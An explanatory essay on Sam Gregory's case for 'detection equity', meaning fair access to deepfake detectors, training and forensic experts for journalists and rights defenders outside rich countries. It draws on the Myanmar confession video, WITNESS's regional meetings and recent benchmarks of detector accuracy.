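# Sam Gregory's Argument for Detection Equity

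## What is Sam Gregory's argument for detection equity?

Detection equity means fair access to software that can tell AI-made media from real recordings, and to the skills and experts needed to use it. Sam Gregory, who spent 25 years at the human rights organisation WITNESS, argues that the tools and the people who understand them are concentrated in a few rich countries and institutions, while many of the journalists and rights defenders who face suspect videos have access to neither. He set out the argument most fully in a July 2021 post for WITNESS that centres on a video from Myanmar.

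### The Myanmar video

On 23 March 2021, Myanmar's military government, which had seized power the month before, showed a video at a press conference of Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region. In it he said he had given Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's ousted leader, US$600,000 and about 11 kilograms of gold, according to Eleven Media Group's *Myanmar's SAC airs confession video of former Yangon Chief Minister* (2021). Many viewers suspected the video was a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered media that realistically shows people saying or doing things they did not. His lips seemed out of sync with the sound, and people who had met him said the voice was wrong.

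Some of them ran the clip through a detector, software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file, on the public website Deepware. The detector reported a 90% chance that the clip was fake, according to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?*, and the result spread widely online.

Gregory thought the detector was probably wrong. He told KrASIA that the clip was low-resolution and compressed, which makes detection harder, and that a man reading from a teleprompter under duress in a bare room would sound different than in a television interview. In *Is this guy for real?*, he told Coconuts that the visual glitches came from compression and that a forced confession by the minister was more likely than digital manipulation.

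Later events fit that judgement. In October 2021 Phyo Min Thein repeated the claims in court, as The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar's Daw Aung San Suu Kyi Says Ex-Minister's Bribe Claim 'Absurd'* (2021) reported. Suu Kyi denied them and said the junta had probably forced him. The military had little need to fake a statement that its prisoner would make in court, so the testimony makes it more likely, though not certain, that the video was real footage of a coerced man. Gregory wrote "probably" in his 2021 post, but in a later note for MediaCommons he stated flatly that the video was a forced confession and the detectors had erred. He cites no forensic test for the firmer wording, and "probably" still seems the right word.

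The 90% figure misled people partly because it looks like a probability, when it is the software's confidence score for its own verdict. Working out the chance that a clip is fake requires knowing how often the detector errs on clips of that kind and how common fakes are among them. In an invented example, 10 of 100 suspect clips are fake. A detector flags 9 of those 10, but compression causes it to flag 27 of the 90 real clips too, so only a quarter of its 36 flags are correct. Gregory wrote that the people testing the Myanmar clip did not know how such tools work or in what conditions, and that they had no expert to ask.

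### Gregory and WITNESS

WITNESS helps people use video to document human rights abuses. Gregory joined in 2000, led its programmes for many years and then served as executive director for three and a half years. He stepped down on 28 August 2026, as WITNESS had announced, and is now a visiting scholar at American University, according to his contributor page at Tech Policy Press. In 2018 he launched "Prepare, Don't Panic", an initiative on deepfakes and other synthetic media. Synthetic media includes all images, audio and video that AI has made or altered, whether or not they are deceptive.

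The organisation's work depends on courts and the public believing real footage, so talk of an "end of truth" threatens that work almost as much as fakes do. This helps explain why Gregory gives so much weight to false claims that footage is fake, and why he has spent years telling people that deepfakes were rarer than the headlines suggested.

### What people asked for in three regions

Gregory's argument grew out of meetings, including one in February 2019 where WITNESS and George Washington University brought together journalists who verify online footage and researchers in media forensics, who examine files for signs of how they were made or altered. The two groups had different needs. Journalists had to decide quickly, often about poor-quality clips, and Gregory and French reported in *How do we work together to detect AI-manipulated media?* that forensic tools for non-technical people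 were not readily available. WITNESS then held meetings in Brazil, Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, with the stated aim of countering US dominance of the debate.

At a meeting in São Paulo on 25 July 2019, journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists asked for deepfake detectors that were cheap, accessible and explainable to citizens as well as reporters. They also questioned whether detection should be the priority, since most of the deception they saw came from shallowfakes, real footage made misleading by a false caption or a simple edit, without AI. They had no easy way to take a video out of WhatsApp and search for its original. WITNESS's report on the meeting, *Deepfakes*, described deepfake detection as "a luxury" until they had one.

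The Pretoria meeting on 26 November 2019 drew 30 people from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zimbabwe, Britain and Italy. Grassroots groups there feared their own governments more than foreign ones. They imagined doctored videos being used to justify police action or discredit a movement's leaders. *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* (Johnson, 2020) lists what participants wanted: plain documentation of what each detection technique can and cannot do, specialist forensic facilities that several newsrooms could share, updated training for journalists, and communication channels set up before a crisis. Participants had seen what computer scientists could do, and they worried that these techniques would take a long time to reach grassroots groups or even media outlets.

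At the third meeting, in Malaysia on 3 March 2020, 35 people from Southeast Asia, India, Sri Lanka and Taiwan asked for access to detection systems, shared forensic capacity and a database of experts for fact-checkers to consult. When the organisers asked who understood media forensics, nobody said they did. One participant asked whether journalists had a helpline to deepfake experts. Gregory replied that none existed, because the few experts were academics with research to do, and he called a helpline an unmet need that people often raised, according to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020).

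WITNESS chose the guests for the three one-day meetings, briefed them on deepfakes in the morning and asked for solutions in the afternoon. In Brazil and Malaysia, it also asked whether detection tools exist and who has access to them. Some of the agreement between regions therefore reflects the agenda. The demand for better tools against shallowfakes is stronger evidence because it came up even though the programme was about deepfakes. It is also supported by a survey of fact-checks that WITNESS (2020) cited when it compared the regional requests that April. In the survey, made early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 59% of the videos were old or reworked material.

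### The argument in steps

By July 2021 Gregory had turned these requests into an argument, and on 8 November 2023 he put it to a US House subcommittee in written testimony, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023). Drawn together from both texts, it runs:

1. Deepfakes do harm, and so do false claims that real footage is a deepfake.
2. The people who have to answer such claims, among them local journalists, fact-checkers and rights defenders, mostly lack detectors and forensic skills.
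3. The detectors that exist suit other users and other material.
4. A detector without training or expert support can leave people more confused than before.
5. So funders, platforms and researchers should supply tools, training and a route to experts together.

False claims of fakery matter because of the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing real footage as a deepfake. Gregory takes the term from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. In a 2019 interview for European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, he warned that "it's a deepfake" would become an excuse for the powerful. In 2023 he told Congress that such incidents were the most common kind in WITNESS's analysis of deepfake claims. That analysis counts only disputed cases that reached one organisation, so it is little evidence of how common the tactic is elsewhere.

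Gregory concedes in his note for MediaCommons that Myanmar is only a partial fit, because there the junta's opponents were the ones calling a junta video fake. He also cites a case from Georgia, where senior figures in the ruling party dismissed videos of the former president Mikheil Saakashvili announcing his return to the country. He worried that the Myanmar case might get people into the habit of assuming that everything is fake. Soldiers could then use the same excuse, he told Coconuts, against citizens' videos of military abuses.

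Gregory's evidence about who has detection tools is mostly testimony from the meetings and from casework, but the pattern is plausible. Large companies keep some detectors for themselves, researchers publish others as code that few newsrooms can run, and the rest are commercial products. Gregory said in DW Innovation's *In-Depth Interview* that if only the BBC, Deutsche Welle, France 24 and the *New York Times* get access, "that leaves out 90% of the world", though the figure is rhetorical. The material fact-checkers work with adds to the problem. In Malaysia, the forensics researcher Francesco Marra explained that learned detectors generally do better on high-resolution images, whereas fact-checkers mostly receive clips that social networks have already compressed.

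Training matters more than its place in the list suggests, because a free detector on a public website does not solve unequal access on its own. People in Myanmar already had one. Gregory concluded in the 2021 post that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful", and he told Congress that public use of online detectors had increased doubt about real footage. He therefore demands escalation, a way for local journalists to pass cases they cannot settle to qualified forensic analysts. He does not expect every reporter to become an analyst, and suggested to DW Innovation that expertise be based in regional hubs instead.

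Gregory's requests changed with his audience. In 2021 he wanted funders, journalism educators and platforms to pay for forensic training. He also called for a standing group of experts to examine claims of high public interest, agreed rules on who gets which tools, support for open and non-commercial detectors, and help from the companies that build AI media generators, which know their own techniques best. By the 2023 hearing, cloning a voice from a few seconds of audio had become easy, and WITNESS had begun sending suspect files to volunteer and partner experts through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Gregory asked Congress for federal research and investment to improve detection and close what he called the "detection equity" gap. He presented detectors as a complement to provenance records, which describe how a file was made and edited, because many files will not have them.

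Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a group's lack of a tool does not show that the tool is the best thing to buy for it. The people in São Paulo had made this point. Gregory himself told DW Innovation that the clearest and most consistent demand from journalists and fact-checkers was for help in showing that a video is old or comes from somewhere else. He responds by treating shallowfakes and deepfakes as a continuum and asking for work on both. That is reasonable, but a funder with one grant would still have to decide where to put it.

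### Five tests of a detector

The 2021 post also contains a short set of questions for judging whether a detector serves the people Gregory has in mind:

- Is it relevant to real-world problems?
- Is it available to the people who would use it?
- Is it useful, in that a user can interpret and explain the result?
- Is it complementary to what people see and understand? A detector may find manipulation that no eye can detect, and somebody then has to explain to the public why it should distrust what it sees.
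- Does it come with capacity, meaning training for those who use it?

Deepware's performance in Myanmar shows why he wants all five. The site was available to anyone who wanted to upload the clip, but the clip was a poor match for the technology. The output was a percentage that users could not interpret and had not been trained to interpret. Deepware arguably did worst on the fourth test. Viewers had noticed that the lips were out of step with the sound, and the detector seemed to confirm what they had seen, which made its result hard to doubt. Compression was the likelier cause of both the mismatch and the detector's result.

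In the case that opens Gregory's post, people had a detector, but it was unsuitable and they had no one to tell them so.

### Two meanings of the gap

Later uses of the phrase "detection equity gap" reflect that distinction. In the 2023 testimony the gap is mainly one of access, because the tools "are not available to some of the people who need them most". In November 2024 Gregory's colleague shirin anlen, who writes the name in lower case, used the phrase for the difference between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are in high-stakes situations. *TRIED*, a 2026 conference paper by anlen and Wojciak on WITNESS's checklist for judging detectors, defines it the same way. Both texts describe the gap as widest in the global majority, WITNESS's term for the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West.

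The meanings overlap. Gregory also told Congress that tools should be effective and "grounded in local contexts". *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021), which Gregory co-wrote, separates detection access (who may use the tools, and on what terms) from detection utility (how well the tools work). It defines equity more broadly than access alone, as the fair provision of both access and the capacity to use it. Even so, a newsroom that closed the gap of 2023 by licensing every detector on the market would still face the gap of 2024 if none of them could give a usable answer about a noisy recording in Arabic.

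To show a gap in access, researchers would survey newsrooms and rights groups in many countries about which detectors they can use, what these cost, who has had training, and how long an expert takes to reply. To show a gap in practical value, they would need to test the detectors themselves on files of known origin that resemble what fact-checkers receive, with similar compression, background noise, languages and accents. They would compare those scores with the laboratory ones, then check whether journalists draw the right conclusion from the output.

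A claim about equity also requires a comparison. A detector that fails equally often on compressed video from Manila and Manchester is weak, but not unequal. To support the claim that the global majority fares worse, someone has to run the same tools on comparable files from both places, because a collection of failed cases cannot show a difference on its own.

The remedies also differ. Subsidised licences would give more people access to detectors, and more varied training data would make detectors better at languages such as Arabic, but neither measure would solve both problems.

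## How reliable and explainable are deepfake detectors in real cases?

A newsroom that has a detector still needs usable answers about the files it receives. It will often get them for clean recordings. anlen and Wojciak give the example of a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who speaks straight to the camera with clear sound and no background noise. Detectors are very accurate on clips like that, but fact-checkers seldom receive them.

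### How a detector works

Developers train a model to separate files known to be real from files known to be fake, without specifying what to look for. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model picks up statistical traces that AI generators leave in a file, many of them invisible to people. For a new file, the model computes a score between 0 and 1, and the tool labels the file fake if the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe how the detector from their company, BitMind, handles video. It samples about 16 frames, scores them in groups and combines the results, giving most weight to the groups with the most decisive scores.

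The traces differ between generators, so detectors struggle with new ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. BitMind's image detector scored at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators but only 0.856 on one called Hourglass. Most current generators build a compressed version of an image and then expand it, whereas Hourglass works on the pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector had partly learned to recognise the expansion step.

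Detectors also go out of date. A BitMind video model from November 2025 scored 0.864 on clips from newer generators. The April 2026 version, which was trained on output from those generators, scored 0.936.

Real files can also differ from a detector's training data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, compared political images from social media with the images in standard training sets and found clearly different patterns of fine detail in both the real and the fake ones. The training sets rely heavily on celebrity portraits and high-quality photographs, while most of the social media images were small and compressed. A detector still produces a score for a file unlike anything in its training data, and that score need not be near the middle of the scale.

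### What goes wrong in practice

Much of the trouble detectors have comes from compression. Social networks and messaging apps shrink files by discarding fine detail, which contains many of the traces that detectors look for. A video that appeared to show the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine was of such poor quality that detection tools were ineffective, anlen and Wojciak report. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes worse cases, including a clip of Israeli strikes on a Tehran street that someone had made by filming CCTV footage playing on a monitor.

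The effect also appears in controlled tests. On one set of images, BitMind's AUC was 0.936 for the originals, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. But Lin and colleagues found that further compression or blurring barely changed most detectors' results on their political files, probably because social networks had already removed the detail. If so, a journalist gains little by handling a forwarded file carefully and would do better to look for an earlier copy.

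Audio brings other problems. In one case from Sudan's civil war, experts could not reach a conclusion about a suspected walkie-talkie recording, because radio speech often has different frequencies from the audio in training data. In another Sudanese case, the tool could not process the local language. WITNESS's experts had language problems again in 2025 with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects. Wojciak and anlen think audio detectors are moving towards models that work equally well in any language, but a human reviewer who does not speak the language will still miss some of their mistakes.

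Background music, which anyone making a deepfake can add, may be a bigger weakness than language. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that audio models were 18% less accurate on clips with music and missed far more of the fakes.

The evidence on skin tone is thinner. Detection results for a suspected deepfake video of a Ghanaian politician were uncertain. In *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, anlen (2025) attributes this partly to compression and partly to the politician's darker skin, but one video with both features cannot show how much each contributed. Skin tone is still a plausible factor. Research cited by anlen and Wojciak shows that popular training sets consist largely of white faces, which they say made detectors more likely to label non-white faces as fake.

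Many detectors also examine only faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions, fires or night-time fighting. Small edits are also hard to detect. When software had replaced only part of an image, BitMind's detector, at its usual threshold, missed roughly half of the fakes from several editing tools. Harmless edits can also cause false alarms. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a tool flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle to mark a key area.

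### What later tests measured

Gregory told Congress in 2023 that detection in real-world conditions was unlikely to exceed 85–90% accuracy, even with several techniques combined. Generators and detectors have both changed a lot since then, so later tests are a better guide.

Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, that circulated in 2024. Most came from people who uploaded suspicious files to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, or flagged them on social media. Seven people labelled the files by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI. The researchers then ran open-source and commercial detectors on them.

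Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly about US politics. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's April 2026 detector on 814 videos from the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection. They were testing their own product but also published its weak results.

| Test | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, best commercial tool | 82% | 78% | 89% |
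| Lin and colleagues, best commercial tool | 93.5% | 77.3% | not tested |
| Miyachi and Uys, BitMind's own tool | no accuracy given | 73% | not tested |

The best image tool in 2025 scored above Gregory's range, while the video tools scored well below it. I would not read much more into the percentages, because accuracy depends heavily on the mix of files tested.

About four in five clips in Lin and colleagues' video set were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 81.5%, more than any of the three commercial tools. Only about 32 of the videos were real, too few to estimate precisely how often the tools label real videos as fake.

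Chandra and colleagues' figures are biased in both directions. People tended to upload files they could not judge themselves, which made the test harder than everyday use. But the labellers dropped every file they could not classify, which a journalist cannot do. They also relied partly on commercial detectors for some difficult audio clips, so the 89% for audio is probably too high.

Free tools did much worse. The open-source models that Chandra and colleagues tested had AUCs 45–50% lower than on the academic datasets their developers had used to report results, and several did no better than guessing. This matters for newsrooms that cannot pay for a commercial licence. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reviews such evaluations and calls the evidence on real-world accuracy "consistently discouraging".

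A newer collection, the MNW benchmark, should allow better tests. Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS released it in July 2025, and Gregory co-wrote the accompanying paper, *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025). It has more than 50,000 AI-made files, including 40,000 audio clips from 40 voice generators and images from 43 image generators. WITNESS added real cases from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which experts had labelled likely manipulated, likely authentic or "inconsistent", meaning they could not reach a conclusion. Keeping those unresolved files makes the collection more like the material fact-checkers receive. The paper reports no detector scores, so it does not yet show how well any tool performs.

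### What the 36% figure shows

According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the cases that the Rapid Response Force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor file quality or unrepresentative training data. The announcement mentions over 40 real cases, so if the percentage refers to those, it amounts to about 15 cases.

This is good evidence that detection often fails on the files that worry journalists most, even when specialists run the tools, but weak evidence about files in general, because fact-checkers send in the cases they cannot settle themselves. An inconclusive result is also usually less harmful to a journalist than a wrong one.

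Nor does the figure measure inequality between regions, since WITNESS has no comparison group of similar cases from Western newsrooms.

Chandra and colleagues retrained open-source audio models on part of their collection and found them on average 7% less accurate on non-English clips than on English ones. This supports the claim of unequal performance, but the comparison groups all other languages together, and the non-English clips may also have differed in noise or recording quality. The researchers found no significant difference by skin colour in images, but they caution that the image models performed so poorly overall that a difference could have been hard to see. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the explanation for the Ghanaian case.

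### Why a good detector can still raise many false alarms

When fakes are rare, many of a detector's alarms are false, even if it handles compression well. For example, if 10 of 100 clips are fake, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of both real and fake clips, the top of Gregory's 2023 range, would flag 9 fakes and 9 real clips, so half of its alarms would be false. If 50 were fake, it would flag 45 fakes and 5 real clips, and 90% of its alarms would be correct.

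On real-world video, BitMind's detector caught 58% of fakes and cleared 86% of real clips at the usual threshold. If 10 of 100 clips were fake, it would flag about 6 fakes and 12 real clips, so two in three flagged clips would be real.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. When Miyachi and Uys set it so that 1% of real clips triggered an alarm, the detector caught 24% of the fakes. An organisation that mainly wants to protect genuine footage of abuses might accept that trade-off, while one screening for election fakes might not. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users can rarely choose a threshold well. They do not know which of their files are fake, the kinds of fakes keep changing, and a threshold that worked last year may not work now.

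### What a journalist can do with a score

A score would be easier to use if it matched the real odds. Researchers call this calibration, and *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) treats it as part of any proper evaluation. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the files it scores at 80% are fake.

BitMind's detector shows how inaccurate confidence scores can be. It was underconfident on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 files, giving scores of around 65% to groups in which about 87% of the files were fake. On a large set of degraded images it was badly overconfident, with scores off by 48 percentage points on average. A user who sees a score of 65% can't tell whether the detector is being underconfident or overconfident.

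Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that they found confidence scores hard to interpret, according to anlen and Wojciak. The scores are even harder to defend in public. In Mexico, journalists ran two versions of a picture of President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one tool flagged the original photograph as manipulated. A reporter who had published one of those results could not have defended it against someone who cited a conflicting one.

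Audiences may want reasons even when the answer is obvious. Fact-checkers asked the Rapid Response Force for a detailed analysis of a plainly manipulated video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, so they could explain it to readers. Genuine footage is harder to defend because it has no signs of manipulation for a tool to point to. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake, the useful evidence included the multiple camera angles, the large crowd and the sign-language interpreter, none of which appear in a detector's score.

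Gregory said when WITNESS launched TRIED that faulty detection which the public cannot easily understand "makes it easy to deny the real". anlen and Wojciak want tools to replace labels such as "real" and "fake" with descriptions of degree, and to show:

- which moments or areas of the file look synthetic
- what kinds of material the developers trained the tool on
- which languages and file qualities it handles badly
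- when the developers last updated it

The first item would have helped in the Georgian case, since anyone could have seen that the tool was reacting to a red circle. But an explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. In Myanmar, highlighting the minister's mouth would have seemed to confirm what viewers already suspected. The information about training and limits is therefore just as important, although publishing too much of it could help people evade detection.

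### The TRIED Benchmark

TRIED stands for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection". anlen and Wojciak based it on the Rapid Response Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. It has six criteria:

- **Real-world performance:** the tool works on compressed, noisy and unfamiliar files.
- **Transparency:** users can understand the result and the tool's limits.
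- **Accessibility:** the intended users can afford the tool and run it with their skills and internet connection.
- **Fairness:** the tool works consistently across languages, regions and groups of people.
- **Durability:** developers keep it up to date and withdraw it when they stop.
- **Integration:** it fits alongside other ways of checking a file, such as finding the original source.

These cover most of the ground of Gregory's five questions from 2021, with more attention to fairness and maintenance.

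Despite its name, the TRIED benchmark is a checklist that developers fill in about their own tools, whereas the benchmarks above run detectors on a fixed set of files. Developers get three points for each "yes", two for a justified plan and one for a justified "no". They report whether they tested the tool on real-world examples, but the checklist sets no maximum error rate. A tool could therefore earn many points for good documentation and still do badly on Arabic audio. The checklist is most useful as a list of questions for a newsroom to ask before buying a detector, and the newsroom would need to check the answers against independent tests.

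In its *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025), WITNESS asked the US standards agency NIST to adopt frameworks like its own TRIED checklist, require fairness audits and set minimum requirements for detectors. This proposal is not evidence that NIST or any developer has adopted the checklist's criteria. In their 2026 paper, anlen and Wojciak wrote that there were still no settled guidelines on what a detector should tell its users.

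## Who should get detection tools, and is wider access worth funding?

A detector can be used to check a suspect video or to test whether one's own fake will pass. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes how wider access therefore makes detectors easier for forgers to evade. Restricting access keeps a detector effective for longer, but it favours large, well-connected organisations over the local reporters and rights groups Gregory has in mind.

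### Five levels of access

There are several options between publishing a detector and keeping it secret. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya list five levels, here from the most open to the most closed:

- **Published model:** anyone can download the trained detector and run it.
- **Open service:** anyone can submit files to the detector, almost without limit.
- **Published method:** researchers describe the design but keep the trained model to themselves.
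- **Controlled service:** approved users can submit files, and the owner can cap or withdraw their access.
- **Private use:** one organisation runs the detector and tells nobody else that it exists.

Publishing only the method is a compromise that mainly helps organisations with enough data and computing power to train the detector themselves, and it gives a small newsroom nothing it can use.

Keeping detectors secret works better against some forgers than others. Most people who make fakes use apps that others built, and withholding detectors slows the improvement of those apps. It does much less against a state intelligence agency, which may be able to steal a detector or build its own version. The grassroots groups at WITNESS's Pretoria meeting feared their own governments most, so restricting access could deny them a tool without doing much to stop the forger they worry about.

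Secrecy doesn't improve a weak detector, and there is little accuracy to protect if the detector already fails on ordinary compressed files. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2020 competition funded by Facebook, the best entry was right about 65% of the time on videos from real users, even though nobody had made those videos to defeat it.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya conclude that no single approach is best, but they outline a tiered system. A few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly. Civil society hubs would vet local users, train them and give them monitored access to weaker versions, then pass potentially harmful cases up to better tools. Outside funders would probably have to pay for this, and without that money, people in poorer countries could have little access. Even with funding, a local journalist would start with the weaker tool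 and need someone else to decide whether a case deserved a better one.

### What the focus groups wanted

The paper drew on ten advisers, six of whom worked for global media organisations or large technology companies. In early 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society, put the same dilemma to people closer to the problem. They held focus groups of 12 to 15 journalists, fact-checkers, activists, misinformation specialists and community leaders. All the participants had attended the earlier meetings on Brazil or Sub-Saharan Africa.

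The organisers assumed at the start that an intermediary would control access to detectors, and many participants were inclined to agree. They wanted support for journalists and fact-checkers who would use detectors daily, for publicly trusted leaders, and for community groups under attack. But they also wanted open tools, because under a controlled system the most vulnerable and worst-funded groups might never get approval, and commercial products might dominate. Many participants also supported free and open-source software on principle.

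Participants were also wary of intermediaries. Organisers from abroad might assume that a country's biggest media house is trusted, or overlook its ties to government and business. A reporter with a damaging video of a minister, for example, could hardly send it to a broadcaster owned by the minister's ally. They therefore wanted to know who is trusted in each place before anyone gets the power to grant access.

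The possible intermediaries in Gregory's account include the International Fact-Checking Network, the Brazilian investigative journalism association Abraji, and WITNESS. WITNESS ran the discussion, so its inclusion is weak evidence that participants preferred it. The call for open access is more persuasive because it went against the organisers' starting assumption.

### Gregory's rules for access

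In 2021, Gregory called for agreed access rules to try to meet both demands. He wanted principles first, then a working protocol, with attention to how urgently journalists, civil society leaders and community-level groups around the world need detection tools.

*Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* (Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz, 2020) describes a staged release that a Partnership on AI committee recommended for the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Trusted users would get a licence immediately, while the public would wait perhaps six months to a year for the code. The delay would give defenders a head start, but newer generators might make the code much less useful before a small newsroom outside the trusted group received it.

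Gregory also wanted support for non-commercial tools, and later experience supports this. According to anlen and Wojciak, some free or cheap detectors become more expensive once they have many users, which hurts newsrooms that have come to rely on them. A funder that pays for a one-year licence could leave a newsroom with the same problem. There are also barriers besides price. A fact-checker told WITNESS that a voice tool was unusable for people who could not program in Python, and unclear rules on data storage can deter people from uploading sensitive footage.

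Gregory wanted companies that build AI media generators to provide resources specific to their techniques, on terms that protect their intellectual property, and he suggested writing this into industry codes of conduct. Early samples from a new generator could shorten the period in which detectors miss its output. A voluntary code would not cover companies that refuse to sign, or people who modify freely available generators.

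Gregory acknowledged the need to reconcile open tools with the risk that forgers would learn from them, but he did not say how. In the TRIED Benchmark, anlen and Wojciak partly answer this by recommending that developers disclose a detector's scope and limits but keep its source code and the specific patterns it looks for private. They also warn regulators that demanding too much detail could weaken the tools.

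This division makes sense for journalists. It helps them to know that a detector handles Khmer badly, but the code would mean little to most of them. However, the recommendation conflicts with the focus groups' request for open-source detectors, whose code would be public. Under the recommendation, users must also trust a developer's description of a detector unless independent testers get fuller access.

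### Are tools without support "more dangerous than useful"?

Gregory bases this claim on the Myanmar video and on what the focus groups told him. The conflicting detector results in Mexico are another example. But these cases became known because something went wrong. A reporter who confirms a crude fake with a free detector has no reason to contact WITNESS. The cases show that unsupported tools can do harm, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit.

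Researchers could settle the matter by giving the same files to three groups of journalists, one with no detector, one with a detector alone, and one with a detector plus training, and comparing how often each group reached the right answer. Journalists who abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong score would be relying too much on the detector. Gregory cites no such experiment, so "can be dangerous" would be a safer claim than "more dangerous than useful".

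Over-reliance on detection tools is still a plausible worry. At the Partnership on AI's workshops in May 2020, several participants said that journalists, unlike professional fact-checkers, often know little about verifying media and do not see it as their job. A journalist without that knowledge has little to weigh against a detector's percentage score. Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz also warned that showing the public results designed for specialists could damage trust in the media when the detector is wrong.

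The claim, as Gregory uses it, also doesn't justify withholding detectors. He wanted open tools to come with training. Two studies of people judging images by eye suggest that whether this would work depends on what the training teaches.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 analysts 30 minutes of training. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because the share of real images they identified correctly rose by 14.2 points. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), which had 184 participants, a short session raised the trained group's accuracy by only 3.69 points. The trained participants got better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones.

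Some training makes viewers more suspicious of genuine footage, which could hurt the people WITNESS works with. Training programmes should therefore report their effects on real and fake files separately. Neither study gave people a detector, so we don't know how well training prevents them from relying too much on a detector's score.

### Can people learn to spot fakes themselves?

In 2023 Gregory argued that it is unreasonable to expect people to spot fakes by eye. If training could change that, newsrooms would need detectors less. The best evidence that training might work comes from *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, *PNAS*, June 2026).

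The method relies on the fact that AI faces tend to be unusually average, meaning they are more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real faces but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People notice these qualities but often misread them, assuming an odd-looking face is fake when real faces are more likely to look odd.

In *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, Yildirim (2026) describes how researchers trained 45 people over six blocks of 96 tasks. Participants saw faces labelled as real or AI-generated and rated them on qualities such as symmetry, but had to work out for themselves how those qualities related to the labels. The researchers then tested them on new faces.

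*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports a test in which participants picked the AI face out of three. Training raised their average accuracy from 40%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, to 80%. Everyone improved, and only afterward did participants' confidence match their accuracy. A control study ruled out taking the test twice as the cause of the improvement, and a Canadian laboratory obtained similar results.

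This is a large effect for about an hour of practice, but it has little bearing on Gregory's view. The AI faces were all still images of invented people, made with a single generator from 2021, StyleGAN3. A deepfake of a politician copies a real person's face, including its distinctive features, so viewers may not be able to detect it by looking for an unusually average face. The training would not have helped anyone judge whether the former chief minister in the Myanmar video was speaking his own words, and it does not apply to audio.

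Dawel and colleagues do not yet know whether the method works on other generators or how long the benefit lasts. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports an encouraging result on duration from a separate programme, whose training was still effective after 20 days. For now, training like this could help people recognise fake profile pictures, but most of the files in Gregory's argument need other methods.

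### Should the money go elsewhere?

#### Shallowfakes

Leibowicz, Stray and Saltz agreed in 2020 with the objection from São Paulo that most deception relied on simple techniques. Gregory accepted this early on, and in a 2021 post he passed on requests for better reverse video search and ways to track known fakes across platforms.

Tools that search for original footage are worth funding. Participants in the 2020 workshops found only one kind of explanation clearly and widely useful, which was a verified copy of the original. Anyone can compare two videos, and finding an original may also help defend genuine footage that somebody has called fake. But evidence from 2020 is a poor guide to how common shallowfakes are now, because AI generation has since become so much cheaper. Search also can't help with clips generated entirely by AI, because they have no original.

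#### The wrong threat

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers prepared for a threat that did not arrive. Of 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025, 71% dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video, mainly of public figures. Yet Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a major 2024 election. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than detection software, caught most of the election deepfakes.

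The fastest-growing harms were AI-made sexual abuse material and scam calls to families and companies using cloned voices. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online, assessed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. A website where journalists upload suspect files does little to help victims of either harm. Someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude needs the image taken down, and someone on a scam call needs a warning during the call.

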